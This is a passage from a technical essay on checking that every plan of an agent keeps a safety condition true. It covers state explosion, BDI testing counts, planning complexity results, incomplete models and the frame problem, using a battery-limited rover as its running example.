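They do not remove the need to state the right claim about the right model. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a program checked. But the result depends on about 26,000 lines that describe the required properties and the processor's behaviour, and a mistake there could make a valid proof useless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that these descriptions are now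 the bottleneck. They cite a benchmark in which language models wrote formal descriptions of existing systems. Nearly all the descriptions were correctly written, but they scored only about 46% on agreement with the real code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, which stands to benefit from this argument, but the rover example illustrates it too. The rover's parity proof would pass every check even if the real rover used two units for some moves.

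Better tools also cannot guarantee that a short inductive statement exists. In a finite model where the claim is true, a complete list of the reachable states is always an inductive statement, but producing that list is the search that the proof was meant to avoid. The tool that Cao and colleagues built has a similar last resort, which is to exclude all the bad states it has found so far, one by one, if the language model finds no suitable fact. This ensures that the tool eventually finishes on a finite model, but the list of excluded states may grow with the number of states in the model.

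## How the number of possible futures grows

One argument against verifying an agent before it acts is that showing that every plan keeps a condition true requires checking every possible future, and realistic settings have too many futures for this to be practical. Kaminka makes a similar argument in *Execution Monitoring and Diagnosis in Multi-Agent Environments* about agents whose sensors and actions may fail. Kaminka writes that the "explosive number of states" in complex environments prevents designers with limited resources from predicting all failures, so agents must detect and diagnose failures while they run.

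An inductive proof checks only the start and each kind of action, so an engineer who has one doesn't need to examine any futures. Without one, the number of futures matters, and it depends on whether a future means a reachable state or a path, which is a whole sequence of actions and their outcomes. For example, the rover with B = 7 has infinitely many plans but only 19 reachable states.

### Facts about the world

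Each yes-or-no fact in a model doubles the number of possible states. Twenty facts give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, and a program that examines a million states per second would check them all in about a second. Sixty facts give about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ states, which would take the same program about 36,500 years. Faster hardware helps little, since a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more facts in the same time. A battery with 1,024 possible levels also multiplies the number of states by as much as ten yes-or-no facts do.

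These figures are upper limits, because some combinations may never arise. Suppose the rover's track has 20 cells beyond the depot, and its state records which cells the rover has visited. The rover can't reach cell 5 without passing through cells 1 to 4, so only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible records ever occur. If each cell is instead one move from the depot, the rover can visit any of them and skip the rest, so every record can occur.

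### Several activities at once

An agent with several goals can switch between them after any step. Suppose it has three plans of four steps each and must carry out each plan's steps in order. Twelve steps have 12! possible orders, but only one in 4! of these keeps a given plan's steps in order, so we divide by 4! for each plan. This leaves 12! / (4! × 4! × 4!) = 34,650 ways to interleave the plans.

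| Plans of four steps | Ways to interleave them | Combinations of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 25 |
| 3 | 34,650 | 125 |
| 4 | 63,063,000 | 625 |
| 5 | 305,540,235,000 | 3,125 |

The last column counts the possible combinations of progress across the plans. Each plan has completed between 0 and 4 steps, so three plans have 5³ = 125 combinations. If every step uses one unit of charge, the agent's progress also determines its battery level, and a search that records the states it has examined can cover all 34,650 orders by examining 125 states. But if two plans turn the same camera, its direction depends on which plan turned it last, so the state must also include the direction.

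Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, measured this kind of growth in a warehouse where three robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off station. The robots compete for space, and their actions can fail. The safety requirements concern their battery levels and locations. A program first built a model of everything the robots might do, and the model checker NuSMV then checked it. These are the results on a laptop when the robots' deliveries involve both pick-up stations:

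| Deliveries per robot | States | Time to build the model | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,338 | 3.6 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 22,572 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| 3 | 45,743 | 6 hours 57 minutes | 24 minutes |

Yang and Holvoet present this as the state explosion that limits model checking. They compare the largest model, which has 45,743 states, with one that has only 1,799 because all three robots use the same station. However, 45,743 states is not many, since Shrinah and Eder ran a different model checker on artificial models with about a million. In the warehouse, most of the time went into building the model from the robots' program, and the building time grew about 117-fold while the number of states grew 14-fold. Building the model faster would therefore help more here than reducing the number of possible futures.

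### Alternative plans and failures

When a plan fails, a BDI agent usually tries another of its ready-made plans. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, asked whether such agents can be tested thoroughly. By a strict standard, a thorough test covers every path through the program, so they calculated how many paths a goal-plan tree contains.

Their trees are uniform. Each goal has j alternative plans, each plan above the bottom level has k subgoals, and there are d levels of goals. If nothing fails, the number of ways to achieve a goal is the sum over its plans, because the agent needs only one of them. The number of ways to complete a plan is the product over its subgoals, because the agent needs them all. The number of successful paths is therefore:

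**j^(1 + k + k² + … + k^(d−1))**

The exponent is the number of goals the agent meets in one run. With j = k = 2 and d = 3, the agent meets 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 goals and chooses between two plans for each, which gives 2⁷ = 128 paths.

Now suppose that any action can fail. When a plan fails, the agent tries another plan for the same goal, and the goal fails only when no plans are left. Without failures, a goal with two plans, one consisting of action a and the other of action b, has two paths. With failure handling, it has six: either action can be tried first and succeed, either can succeed after the other has failed, and both can fail in either order.

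For the general case, let s be the number of ways in which each of a goal's plans can succeed, and f the number of ways in which it can fail. The goal then has this many successful and failed paths:

**S = j·s + j(j−1)·f·s + … + j!·f^(j−1)·s**

**F = j!·f^j**

The first term of S counts the cases where the agent's first choice succeeds, the second counts those where one plan fails and another succeeds, and so on. A plan one level up can succeed in S^k ways. It can fail at any action or subgoal, after the earlier ones have succeeded in any of their possible ways. If it has one action before the first subgoal and one after each subgoal, it can fail in 1 + (F + S)(1 + S + … + S^(k−1)) ways.

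With j = k = 2, a bottom-level plan has one action, so s = 1 and f = 1. This gives S = 4 and F = 2 for the goal above it, which are the six paths in the example. A plan one level up can succeed in 16 ways and fail in 31, and the goal it serves has 1,024 successful paths and 1,922 failed ones. A goal one level higher has 6,332,669,231,104 successful paths, compared with 128 if nothing could fail. The number grows this fast because each way for one plan to fail can be followed by each way for the next to succeed, so the counts multiply at every level.

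Winikoff and Cranefield implemented two small trees on JACK, an established BDI agent platform, and got exactly the 6 and 162 paths they had calculated. Because real programs are not uniform, they also analysed the tree of an industrial system that Daimler used to manage business processes. It has 57 goals and, without failures, 294,912 successful paths. With failure handling, it has between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰, depending on whether the bottom-level plans have one action each or four. They consider these figures underestimates because the real plans contain further decisions.

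Many of the paths involve an implausible number of failures. A tree with j = k = d = 3 has about 10¹⁰⁷ successful paths, but in most paths more than 40% of the actions fail. If at most a tenth of the actions may fail, about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful paths remain, still far too many to test one by one. The count is also too high because the tree contains no description of the world, so an action can succeed or fail regardless of what happened before. For example, once a rover's drill has broken, every later attempt to drill should fail, but the tree includes paths where some succeed.

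Failure handling is still worth having. If each action has a 5% chance of failing, an agent with this tree fails to achieve its main goal 72% of the time without failure handling, but only 0.81% of the time with it. Winikoff and Cranefield therefore advise against removing it to make testing easier. They conclude that testing a whole BDI system is infeasible, and consider model checking promising because it can cover many cases without checking each one separately.

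### Covering every branch

A less demanding standard, branch coverage, requires the tests to take every branch of the program at least once, but not in every combination. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, calculated how many tests this takes for the same four trees that the earlier study used as illustrations:

| j, k, d | Goals in the tree | Successful paths without failures | Successful paths with failure handling | Tests to cover every branch |
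|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 21 | 128 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 141 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 91 | 1,594,323 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 259 | 1.10 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 |
| 3, 4, 3 | 157 | 1.05 × 10¹⁰ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 10,777 |

An earlier version of the analysis, in *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016), gave about half as many tests, from 78 to 4,767. Running either number of tests is feasible. Failure handling, which adds so many paths, makes little difference to the number of tests needed for branch coverage.

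But branch coverage can miss violations that arise only from a combination of choices. Suppose a rover with B = 10 can choose whether to check its wheels before setting out for cell 3, and whether to make an extra trip back and forth between cells 2 and 3. The direct trip uses six units of battery, and each option uses two more. Two tests, one with only the wheel check and one with only the extra trip, cover every branch, and in both the rover gets home with two units left. If it does both, it gets home with an empty battery. With 20 such yes-or-no choices, two tests would still cover every branch, but they would run only two of the 1,048,576 paths.

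Winikoff notes that testers generally regard branch coverage as a minimum, even for ordinary software. Testers have a further reason to cover every path in an agent, because its actions often depend on what happened earlier. A step that works in one test may fail after a different history.

### Predicting which steps must fail

Kaminka later worked with Barkan on a prediction problem of this kind in *Robots Predictive Execution Monitoring in BDI Recipes*. Their example is a Mars rover that visits three sites and needs its drill only at the last. If the drill breaks on the way to the first site, most BDI systems don't detect this until the rover reaches the third, because they check only the current step. Barkan and Kaminka wanted the robot to work out immediately which future steps had become impossible.

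In their model, the robot follows a "recipe", a graph that shows which behaviours may follow which. A behaviour, such as driving to a site, has preconditions and one or more termination conditions, any of which can end it. The recipe lists the beliefs that a behaviour may change, but not their new values. The algorithm works roughly like this:

1. Start with the current behaviour and the robot's current beliefs.
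2. Mark every belief that the behaviour might change as "unknown".
3. For each combination of termination conditions, make a copy of the beliefs in which those conditions are true.
4. For each copy, find the behaviours that can come next. An unknown belief counts as satisfying any precondition.
5. Continue from each of these behaviours until there are no cases left, or until every connection in the recipe lies on some path that reaches an end.
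6. Remove the connections that no such path uses.

The algorithm treats unknown beliefs as satisfying preconditions, so it never rules out a step that could still happen, but it may keep some that cannot. Barkan and Kaminka also tried the opposite rule, but with it the algorithm nearly always predicted that the whole recipe would fail.

Barkan and Kaminka prove that the simplest kind of recipe, a chain of n behaviours with t termination conditions each and no other changes to beliefs, has at most t^(n−1) paths, because each behaviour except the last can end in t ways. Their shorter account, *Towards Predictive Execution Monitoring in BDI Recipes* (2019), also counts one new set of beliefs for each termination condition.

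Step 3 of the algorithm, however, goes through all subsets of the termination conditions, and t conditions have 2^t subsets, so the bound for the algorithm as written is (2^t)^(n−1). For a chain of five behaviours with nine conditions each, the theorem's bound is 9⁴ = 6,561 paths, whereas the algorithm could produce 512⁴, or about 69 billion. The real number may be lower, since some conditions contradict each other. The algorithm can't try only one condition at a time, because two may become true together. For example, a rover may arrive at a site just as its battery runs low, and the next behaviour may require both.

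Barkan and Kaminka then describe the running time as "super-exponential" even for recipes without cycles or nested behaviours. They argue that such a recipe can have a combinatorial number of routes, each with an exponential number of paths. But multiplying two exponential quantities gives another exponential quantity. A route from the first behaviour to the last passes through some selection of the n − 2 others, and a route through m of them has at most t^(m+1) paths. Adding these up over all selections gives at most:

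**t × (1 + t)^(n−2)**

For a fixed t, this is exponential in n. Replacing t with 2^t to match the algorithm gives much larger numbers, but they are still exponential in n. The growth could be super-exponential in n if longer recipes also had more conditions per behaviour, but the proof doesn't cover this case. The proof also gives only an upper limit on the number of paths for one algorithm, so it can't show that the prediction problem itself is this hard. Cycles are a more serious problem because the basic algorithm treats each lap as a new path and so may never finish.

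The experiments are more informative about practical cost. Barkan and Kaminka generated random recipes with between 2 and 3,906 behaviours and up to 1, 3 or 9 termination conditions for each behaviour. The robot had ten yes-or-no beliefs. The basic algorithm failed to finish even on smaller recipes in three hours, so they compared three ways of skipping unnecessary work:

- Cycle detection abandons a path that returns to the same behaviour with the same beliefs.
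- The "successful visited" method stops following a path when it reaches a behaviour and beliefs from which another path has already reached an end.
- Merging stops following a path as soon as any other path has reached the same point with the same beliefs, whether or not that path has succeeded yet.

The "successful visited" method alone performed as badly as the basic algorithm, so it was tested only in combination with the others. Cycle detection, merging and four combinations each ran 675 times, with a limit of one hour per run. Merging was the fastest and finished the most runs. Cycle detection alone was the slowest, and failed to finish some recipes with only 40 behaviours and one termination condition each. With 3,906 behaviours, very few runs finished under any method. Published BDI systems have between a few dozen and well over a hundred behaviours, so the smaller recipes are more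 relevant.

The number of behaviours did not predict the running time well. Two kinds of recipe had six behaviours each, but the broad one, with many alternatives at one level, took about ten times as long as the deep one. Adding the other two methods to merging rarely helped and sometimes increased the running time.

### Paths and states

Merging works because what can happen next depends on the robot's current behaviour and beliefs, not on how it got there. Cycle detection compares each point only with earlier points on the same path, so if a thousand routes lead to the same point, the algorithm continues from it a thousand times. With merging, it continues once and keeps a list of the other routes so it can still determine which connections to remove.

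For example, a chain of 20 behaviours with nine termination conditions each can have up to 9¹⁹ (about 1.35 × 10¹⁸) paths under Barkan and Kaminka's theorem. But with ten yes-or-no beliefs, there are only 1,024 combinations of beliefs, and so at most 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 pairs of a behaviour and a set of beliefs. A search that merges paths leading to the same pair never processes more pairs than that.

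The same reasoning applies to Winikoff and Cranefield's trees. The tree with 21 goals has about 2.5 × 10¹³ paths with failure handling, including the failed ones. But what the agent can do next depends only on its next action and, for each goal it is currently working on, whether it is trying its first or second plan. Of the 62 actions in the tree, 6 lie below one goal, 24 below two and 32 below three. This gives 6 × 2 + 24 × 4 + 32 × 8 = 364 positions, plus two for the final success or failure. Adding a battery with levels from 0 to 100 and a flag that records whether it has ever been flat gives at most 366 × 101 × 2 = 73,932 states, and searching these would cover all 2.5 × 10¹³ paths.

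The saving is smaller if the agent's actions have lasting effects. If each action in the tree permanently changes a different fact, such as whether the agent has used up a particular tool, two paths with different histories seldom lead to the same state. Winikoff and Cranefield argue for testing every path because of this kind of dependence on the past. However, a search only has to account for the past's effects on the current state, while testers may not be able to observe everything that an earlier failure has changed.

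Planners face large numbers of paths even without failures. Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025), in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, counted the plans for standard planning problems up to a length limit. When the limit was the shortest plan length they could find for each problem, some problems had more than 10¹⁵ plans. When the limit was 50% higher, some had more than 10²¹, and the median was over a million. These figures exclude problems whose plans no tool could count.

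Their tool, Planalyst, translates a problem into a logical formula with exactly one solution per plan, then compiles the formula into a form in which parts shared by many solutions appear only once. It can then quickly calculate, without listing the plans, how many there are, what fraction of them contain a given action, and whether every plan contains it. Queries can also refer to facts about the state, so an engineer could add the flag for a broken maintenance condition to the model and count the plans that set it. The count would show whether violations are rare or common, which a single counterexample can't, but it would cover only plans within the length limit.

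Speck and colleagues compared this with planners that find plans one after another, allowing each tool 30 minutes and 6 GiB of memory per problem. At the lower length limit, the best of those planners, K\*, found the number of plans for 351 of 1,094 problems, and Planalyst did so for 335. At the higher limit, where there are many more plans, Planalyst found the number for 170 problems and K\* for 112. The compiled form can also become too large, and Planalyst gave no answer for 924 problems at the higher limit.

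## What complexity theory proves about the check

When a program runs out of time on a large model, a better program might still succeed. Complexity theory studies how much time and memory a problem requires whatever program solves it. It classifies problems by how the cost grows with n, the length of the problem's description. Rintanen (2016), in *Computational Complexity in Automated Planning and Scheduling*, surveys the classes that matter for planning:

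| Class | Problems in it |
|---|---|
| P | A program can solve them in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps |
| NP | Every "yes" answer has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time |
| coNP | Every "no" answer has such evidence |
| PSPACE | A program can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| EXP | A program can solve them in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps |
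| EXPSPACE | A program can solve them with an exponential amount of memory |
| 2-EXP | A program can solve them in doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2ⁿ) steps |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a program can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for one NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in its class. P lies inside both NP and coNP, which lie inside PSPACE.

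### Finding a plan

Bylander (1994) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete when a state consists of yes-or-no facts and each action's preconditions and effects are lists of facts.

To show that the problem is in PSPACE, Bylander needed a method that uses little memory. A model with n facts has 2ⁿ states, and a shortest plan visits none of them twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ actions. It may still be too long to store, but a program can establish that it exists without storing it. To find out whether the agent can get from state s to state t in at most N actions, the program does the following:

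1. If N = 1, it checks whether s and t are the same, or whether one action leads from s to t.
2. Otherwise, it tries every state m as a midpoint, and applies the same procedure from s to m and from m to t, with half of N for each.
3. It answers "yes" if both halves succeed for some m.

Halving 2ⁿ n times gives 1, so the program needs to store only about n midpoints of n bits each, or about 3,600 bits for 60 facts. But it may have to make as many as 2³⁶⁶⁰ one-action checks, so the method is useful only for the proof. The best practical planners use more memory than the theory requires.

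To show that the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE, Bylander translated a simple model of a computer, the Turing machine, into planning. The machine has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time. Some facts record the symbol in each cell, and others record the head's position and the machine's current mode. Suppose the machine's rules tell it to replace symbol x with y, move right and change its mode. Three actions reproduce this step:

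1. Combine the position, mode and symbol into one temporary fact.
2. Replace x with y.
3. Move the head, set the new mode and delete the temporary fact.

A further action makes the fact "accept" true if the machine accepts its input, so a plan for "accept" exists exactly when the machine accepts. If the machine uses polynomial memory, the planning model has a polynomial number of facts and actions. No action needs more than two preconditions and two effects, so planning remains PSPACE-complete even with actions this small.

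### From one plan to every plan

The flag that records a violation turns the check into a search for one plan that violates C. The flag needs features that Bylander's actions lack, such as an effect that occurs only if C is false. According to Rintanen's tutorial, planning with such features is still PSPACE-complete. The check passes when the answer to the search is "no", but it is still in PSPACE because a program can swap "yes" and "no" without using more memory.

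It is also PSPACE-complete, because any planning problem can be turned into a check. Take a problem with goal set G and add two facts, "finished" and "broken", both false at the start. Let C be "broken is false", make "finished" the only goal, and add one action:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | All the goals in G | "Finished" and "broken" become true |

Every plan for the new goal ends with this action and so breaks C. The new problem has a plan exactly when the original does, so the check fails whenever the original problem has a plan. If the original has none, the check passes because there is no plan that could break C. A fast method for the check would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether any given planning problem has a plan.

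The check doesn't become easier if an engineer first rules out models without plans. Suppose we add another action, "skip", which has no preconditions and makes only "finished" true. A harmless plan then always exists, and every plan keeps C true exactly when the original problem has no plan. The check is therefore just as hard for an engineer who already has a safe plan. Ignoring redundant plans doesn't make it easier either. If a plan uses "finish" to reach the goal, removing its unnecessary actions leaves a plan that still ends with "finish" and breaks C.

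### Limiting the length of plans

The check becomes easier if the engineer considers only plans with at most a polynomial number of actions. It is then in coNP, because a program can simulate a counterexample in the model and confirm in polynomial time that the plan reaches G and breaks C.

Another of Bylander's results implies that the check is coNP-complete even when actions can make facts true but never false. Under this restriction, no plan needs more actions than there are facts, since each useful action makes at least one more fact true. Bylander showed that deciding whether a plan exists is still NP-complete, by translating satisfiability, the problem of choosing values that make a logical formula true, into planning. For each variable, one action sets it to true and another sets it to false, and the agent can take only one of them. Further actions mark the parts of the formula that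 these choices satisfy, and the goal is to mark every part. Adding "finish" to this model turns the planning problem into a check.

The limit's value has to be small, because a limit of 2ⁿ takes few symbols to write but excludes no plan that the search needs. Planning therefore remains PSPACE-complete if the limit is simply a number in the problem's description, as Bylander found.

Rintanen attributes the success of many practical planners partly to their plans often being of polynomial length, which puts the problem of finding them in NP. But a model with short plans can have very long counterexamples. If the rover's model uses 20 yes-or-no facts to record the charge, B can be 1,048,574. The direct trip still takes six moves, but the shortest counterexample takes 1,048,574. An engineer can rely on a length limit only if something prevents the agent from following longer plans.

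For some planning models, nobody knows whether every solvable problem has a short plan. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, studied models in which each action has one precondition and one effect. Finding a plan in these models is at least as hard as any problem in NP, but whether it is in NP is unknown. They used a satisfiability solver to look for the problems that need the most actions to solve. The hardest problem by this measure needs 29 actions with five facts and 39 with six, compared with theoretical limits of 31 and 63. If this maximum grows only polynomially with the number of facts, finding a plan is NP-complete.

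### Uncertain outcomes and limited observation

When actions have uncertain outcomes, most published results concern finding a strategy that is certain to succeed. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, completed the classification for models described by facts. The middle column of the table gives the published results. The right-hand column follows from the argument about the flag, applied to every sequence of actions and outcomes that reaches G:

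| What the agent can observe | Finding a strategy that is certain to reach G | Checking that every course of events that reaches G keeps C |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | EXP-complete (Littman, 1997) | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE-complete (Haslum and Jonsson, 2000) | PSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state | 2-EXP-complete (Rintanen, 2004) | PSPACE-complete |

A strategy is hard to find because it needs a good action for every outcome, then another for every outcome that could follow. An agent that can't observe the state also has to plan using sets of states it might be in. With B = 7, the rover's 64 states form 2⁶⁴ sets, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

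The check has no such alternation because a counterexample is one sequence of events, so the search can choose the actions, their outcomes and, if it is uncertain, the starting state. What the agent can see makes no difference, because the check allows any available action.

A narrower check would cover only strategies that are certain to reach G. This is at least as hard as finding such a strategy, because adding a compulsory "finish" action turns the problem of finding one into this check, as it does for ordinary plans. Checking everything that could happen may therefore be easier than checking only the behaviour of agents with guaranteed strategies.

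Probabilities can make strategies even harder to find. If an agent observes nothing and needs only a certain probability of success, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a suitable plan exists. Rintanen attributes this result to Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003). A longer plan may always raise the chance of success a little, so a search cannot safely stop at any given length. Probabilities don't affect the check, because it depends only on which outcomes are possible.

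Choosing one action at a time does not avoid the difficulty of finding a strategy because, as Rintanen points out in his tutorial, an action is a correct next step only if a complete plan that meets the same requirements begins with it.

### Goals in temporal logic

Some requirements are more complicated than "C holds until G", such as "after every visit to cell 3, recharge before visiting cell 2". An engineer can write them in temporal logic and check whether every course of events satisfies them. Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985 that this kind of check is PSPACE-complete. A program may need more than a single flag to track such a requirement, but it can do so with memory polynomial in the formula's length.

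Finding a strategy for such a goal is much harder. De Giacomo and Vardi proved in 2015 that it is 2-EXP-complete for temporal logic on finite sequences, even if the agent observes everything. The extra difficulty comes from long formulas. Tracking "Reach G, with C true until then" takes only one additional bit, so finding a strategy for it is no harder than for an ordinary goal.

### Numbers without an upper limit

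The results so far assume a finite number of states. Helmert showed in 2002 that when models can contain whole numbers of unlimited size, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a model has a plan. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) describes this result, which holds even if actions only add fixed amounts and preconditions only compare numbers with zero.

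Helmert's proof uses abacus programs, which store numbers in registers and have commands to add 1, subtract 1 or test for zero. Such programs need only two registers to carry out any computation. Helmert represented each register by a number in the planning model and used yes-or-no facts to record which command comes next. A plan exists exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

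Gnad and colleagues showed in 2023 that the problem is undecidable even with only two numbers and one yes-or-no fact. Helal and Lakemeyer proved that an algorithm can always decide it when there are two numbers and no such facts. *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* gives decision methods for some models with more numbers, but these methods cannot handle numbers that depend on each other in a cycle.

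These results concern finding a plan, but adding a "finish" action shows that the check is undecidable too. A breadth-first search eventually finds a counterexample if one exists, but it may run forever if none does.

The rover avoids this problem because its battery has a maximum charge. According to Rintanen's tutorial, planning stays in PSPACE when numbers have fixed limits. An engineer can therefore often avoid undecidability by giving each quantity a realistic maximum, although the resulting model may still be too large to search.

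### Short descriptions of large models

If the engineer has a list of all states and transitions, the check is in P. A breadth-first search examines each transition at most twice, once with the flag unset and once with it set. The check becomes PSPACE-complete when the engineer instead has a short description of a very long list.

When stacking blocks, the number of possible arrangements grows much faster than the number of facts and actions needed to describe the problem. Bylander's model of b blocks has b² + b facts and b³ − b² actions. With three blocks there are 12 facts, 18 actions and 13 possible arrangements. Nine blocks have 90 facts and 648 actions, but according to Rintanen's tutorial they have 4,596,553 arrangements.

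Descriptions can be even shorter if actions contain variables, as in "move any block from any place to any other". Planning can then be EXPSPACE-complete, because such a description may stand for exponentially many separate actions. The search takes no longer than it would if every action were listed separately. The complexity class is higher because complexity is measured relative to the length of the description, which is now shorter.

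Baral and colleagues found the same pattern for k-maintainability, which requires the agent to restore a condition within k undisturbed steps. Deciding whether a suitable control exists takes polynomial time if the model lists its states. If the model describes states with variables instead, the problem is EXP-complete, even for k = 1. It is in PSPACE if there are no outside events and each action has only one possible outcome. These results are about finding a control. Checking a given control only requires following it from each reachable state.

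Another example comes from the logic ATL, which can state that a group of agents has a strategy for achieving something whatever the others do. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman showed that a program can check such a statement in polynomial time when the model is given as a list of its states. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* adapts ATL to agents with plan libraries.

### What the results leave open

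Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, according to Rintanen's tutorial. A proof that P ≠ NP would be enough, because PSPACE contains NP, but P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, as Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It is still unknown whether a program can count the solutions of NP problems in polynomial time, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). A proof that no program can would also show that PSPACE is larger than P.

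A polynomial-time method for the check could therefore exist, though most researchers doubt it. No polynomial-time method can exist for the EXP-complete problems, because EXP is known to be larger than P.

Even a major theoretical advance may not make the check faster in practice. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. The model's algorithm takes less than exponential time, which in theory also speeds up checks with a length limit. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm will never beat the method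 that practical satisfiability solvers use.

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy for the models that engineers build. Bylander showed that finding a plan takes polynomial time if every action has only positive preconditions and a single effect. A slightly modified version of the block-stacking problem belongs to this group, since the planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks. Bylander also cites evidence that most planning problems are easy under certain assumptions about how often each kind occurs.

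Checking every plan can be hard even when finding one is easy. For example, an agent might have n switches that it can turn on or off at any time, and a button that achieves its goal. Pressing the button is a plan with one action. If the required condition C is a complicated logical formula about the switches, every plan keeps C true only if the formula holds for all 2ⁿ settings, and deciding whether it does is coNP-complete. The check is trivial if C is simply "switch 3 is off".

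Complexity theory also suggests a limit on what inductive proofs can do. Verifying that a proposed statement is inductive is a coNP problem, because one state and one action are enough to show that a statement is not inductive. If every safe model had a proof by a short inductive statement, a program could solve the check by guessing the statement and then verifying it. That would put the check in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is smaller than PSPACE. If they are right, some safe models have no short inductive proof.

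## When the model leaves out part of the world

A completed check covers only the model. With B = 7, for example, the search and the parity proof both rely on every move using exactly one unit of charge. An engineer who knows that some moves use more can add them to the model, which gives the search more futures to cover. If the engineer doesn't know this, the result is still correct for the model but may not hold for the real rover.

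### Dropping the classical assumptions

The classical model has one known starting state. Suppose the battery gauge may read one unit too high, so a rover with B = 7 sets out with 6 or 7 units. From 6 units, the direct trip ends with an empty battery. If the engineer trusts the gauge, the search covers 19 reachable states and finds no violation. Including both starting states increases the number to 51, and the search then finds the direct trip from 6 units as a counterexample.

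The model also assumes that effects are predictable. If sand doubles the energy used by one move, the direct trip takes seven units and the rover arrives with a flat battery. Sand also invalidates the parity proof, as a slipping wheel does. If each of the six moves may or may not hit sand, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations of normal and doubled moves. With B = 7, the rover keeps C true in only one of them. With B = 9, it keeps C true with up to two doubled moves, which covers 1 + 6 + 15 = 22 combinations.

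A third assumption is that only the agent changes the world. A real rover may have a heater that switches on in the cold and uses a unit of charge. If this can happen once, before any of the six moves, the direct trip has seven possible courses, and with B = 7 the rover returns home with an empty battery in six of them. If the heater can switch on any number of times, no battery is large enough, because the heater can drain it while the rover stands in cell 3. The weaker standard of k-maintainability doesn't help, because the rover can't recharge in that cell.

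Finally, the result depends on the model including every possible action, and leaving out even a helpful one can make the result wrong. Suppose somebody installs a second charger in cell 3. With B = 7, the rover can now drive to cell 3, recharge, go back and forth twice between cells 3 and 2, and come home with an empty battery. The parity proof fails because recharging in cell 3 makes the sum of cell number and charge 3 + 7 = 10, which is even. A planner whose model lacks the charger would never return this plan, but an operator might order the rover to follow it.

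A model used to support the claim that every plan keeps C true may include events that never happen, though these can cause false alarms. It must include every event that does happen, but nobody can list in advance everything that might affect a rover. Philosophers and AI researchers have long debated how an agent or its designer could know what to include.

### Dennett's robots

The philosopher Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces the difficulty with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 has in its memory the fact that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it does not work out that the bomb will come along, and the explosion destroys R1.

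The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before taking it. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. It is still proving that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels when the bomb explodes. The third robot, R2D1, sorts consequences by relevance so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It has listed thousands to ignore and is still adding more when its bomb explodes.

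The rover's model assumes that anything not listed among an action's effects stays the same, and Dennett connects R1's mistake with this same rule. If the only listed effects of pulling the wagon are that the wagon and the battery are now outside, the bomb stays in the room in this model. An engineer could then give a valid proof that every plan for getting the battery out also separates it from the bomb, but the bomb would still blow up the robot.

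R1D1 has the opposite problem, because most of the consequences it could deduce have nothing to do with the bomb. R2D1 saves no time by labelling these as irrelevant, since it has to examine each one before dismissing it. Dennett concludes that an intelligent agent must ignore most of what it knows without first going through it all, but he offers no method for doing so.

### Stating what an action leaves unchanged

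Dennett calls this whole difficulty the frame problem, but the term originally referred to a narrower one. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes asked how to describe an action in logic without also writing down everything it does not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with a red object in a house. One rule is that painting an object gives it a new colour, and another is that moving it gives it a new position. If somebody paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving it changed its colour.

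A model can include statements that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. Because most actions leave most properties unchanged, M actions and N properties need almost M × N such statements, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

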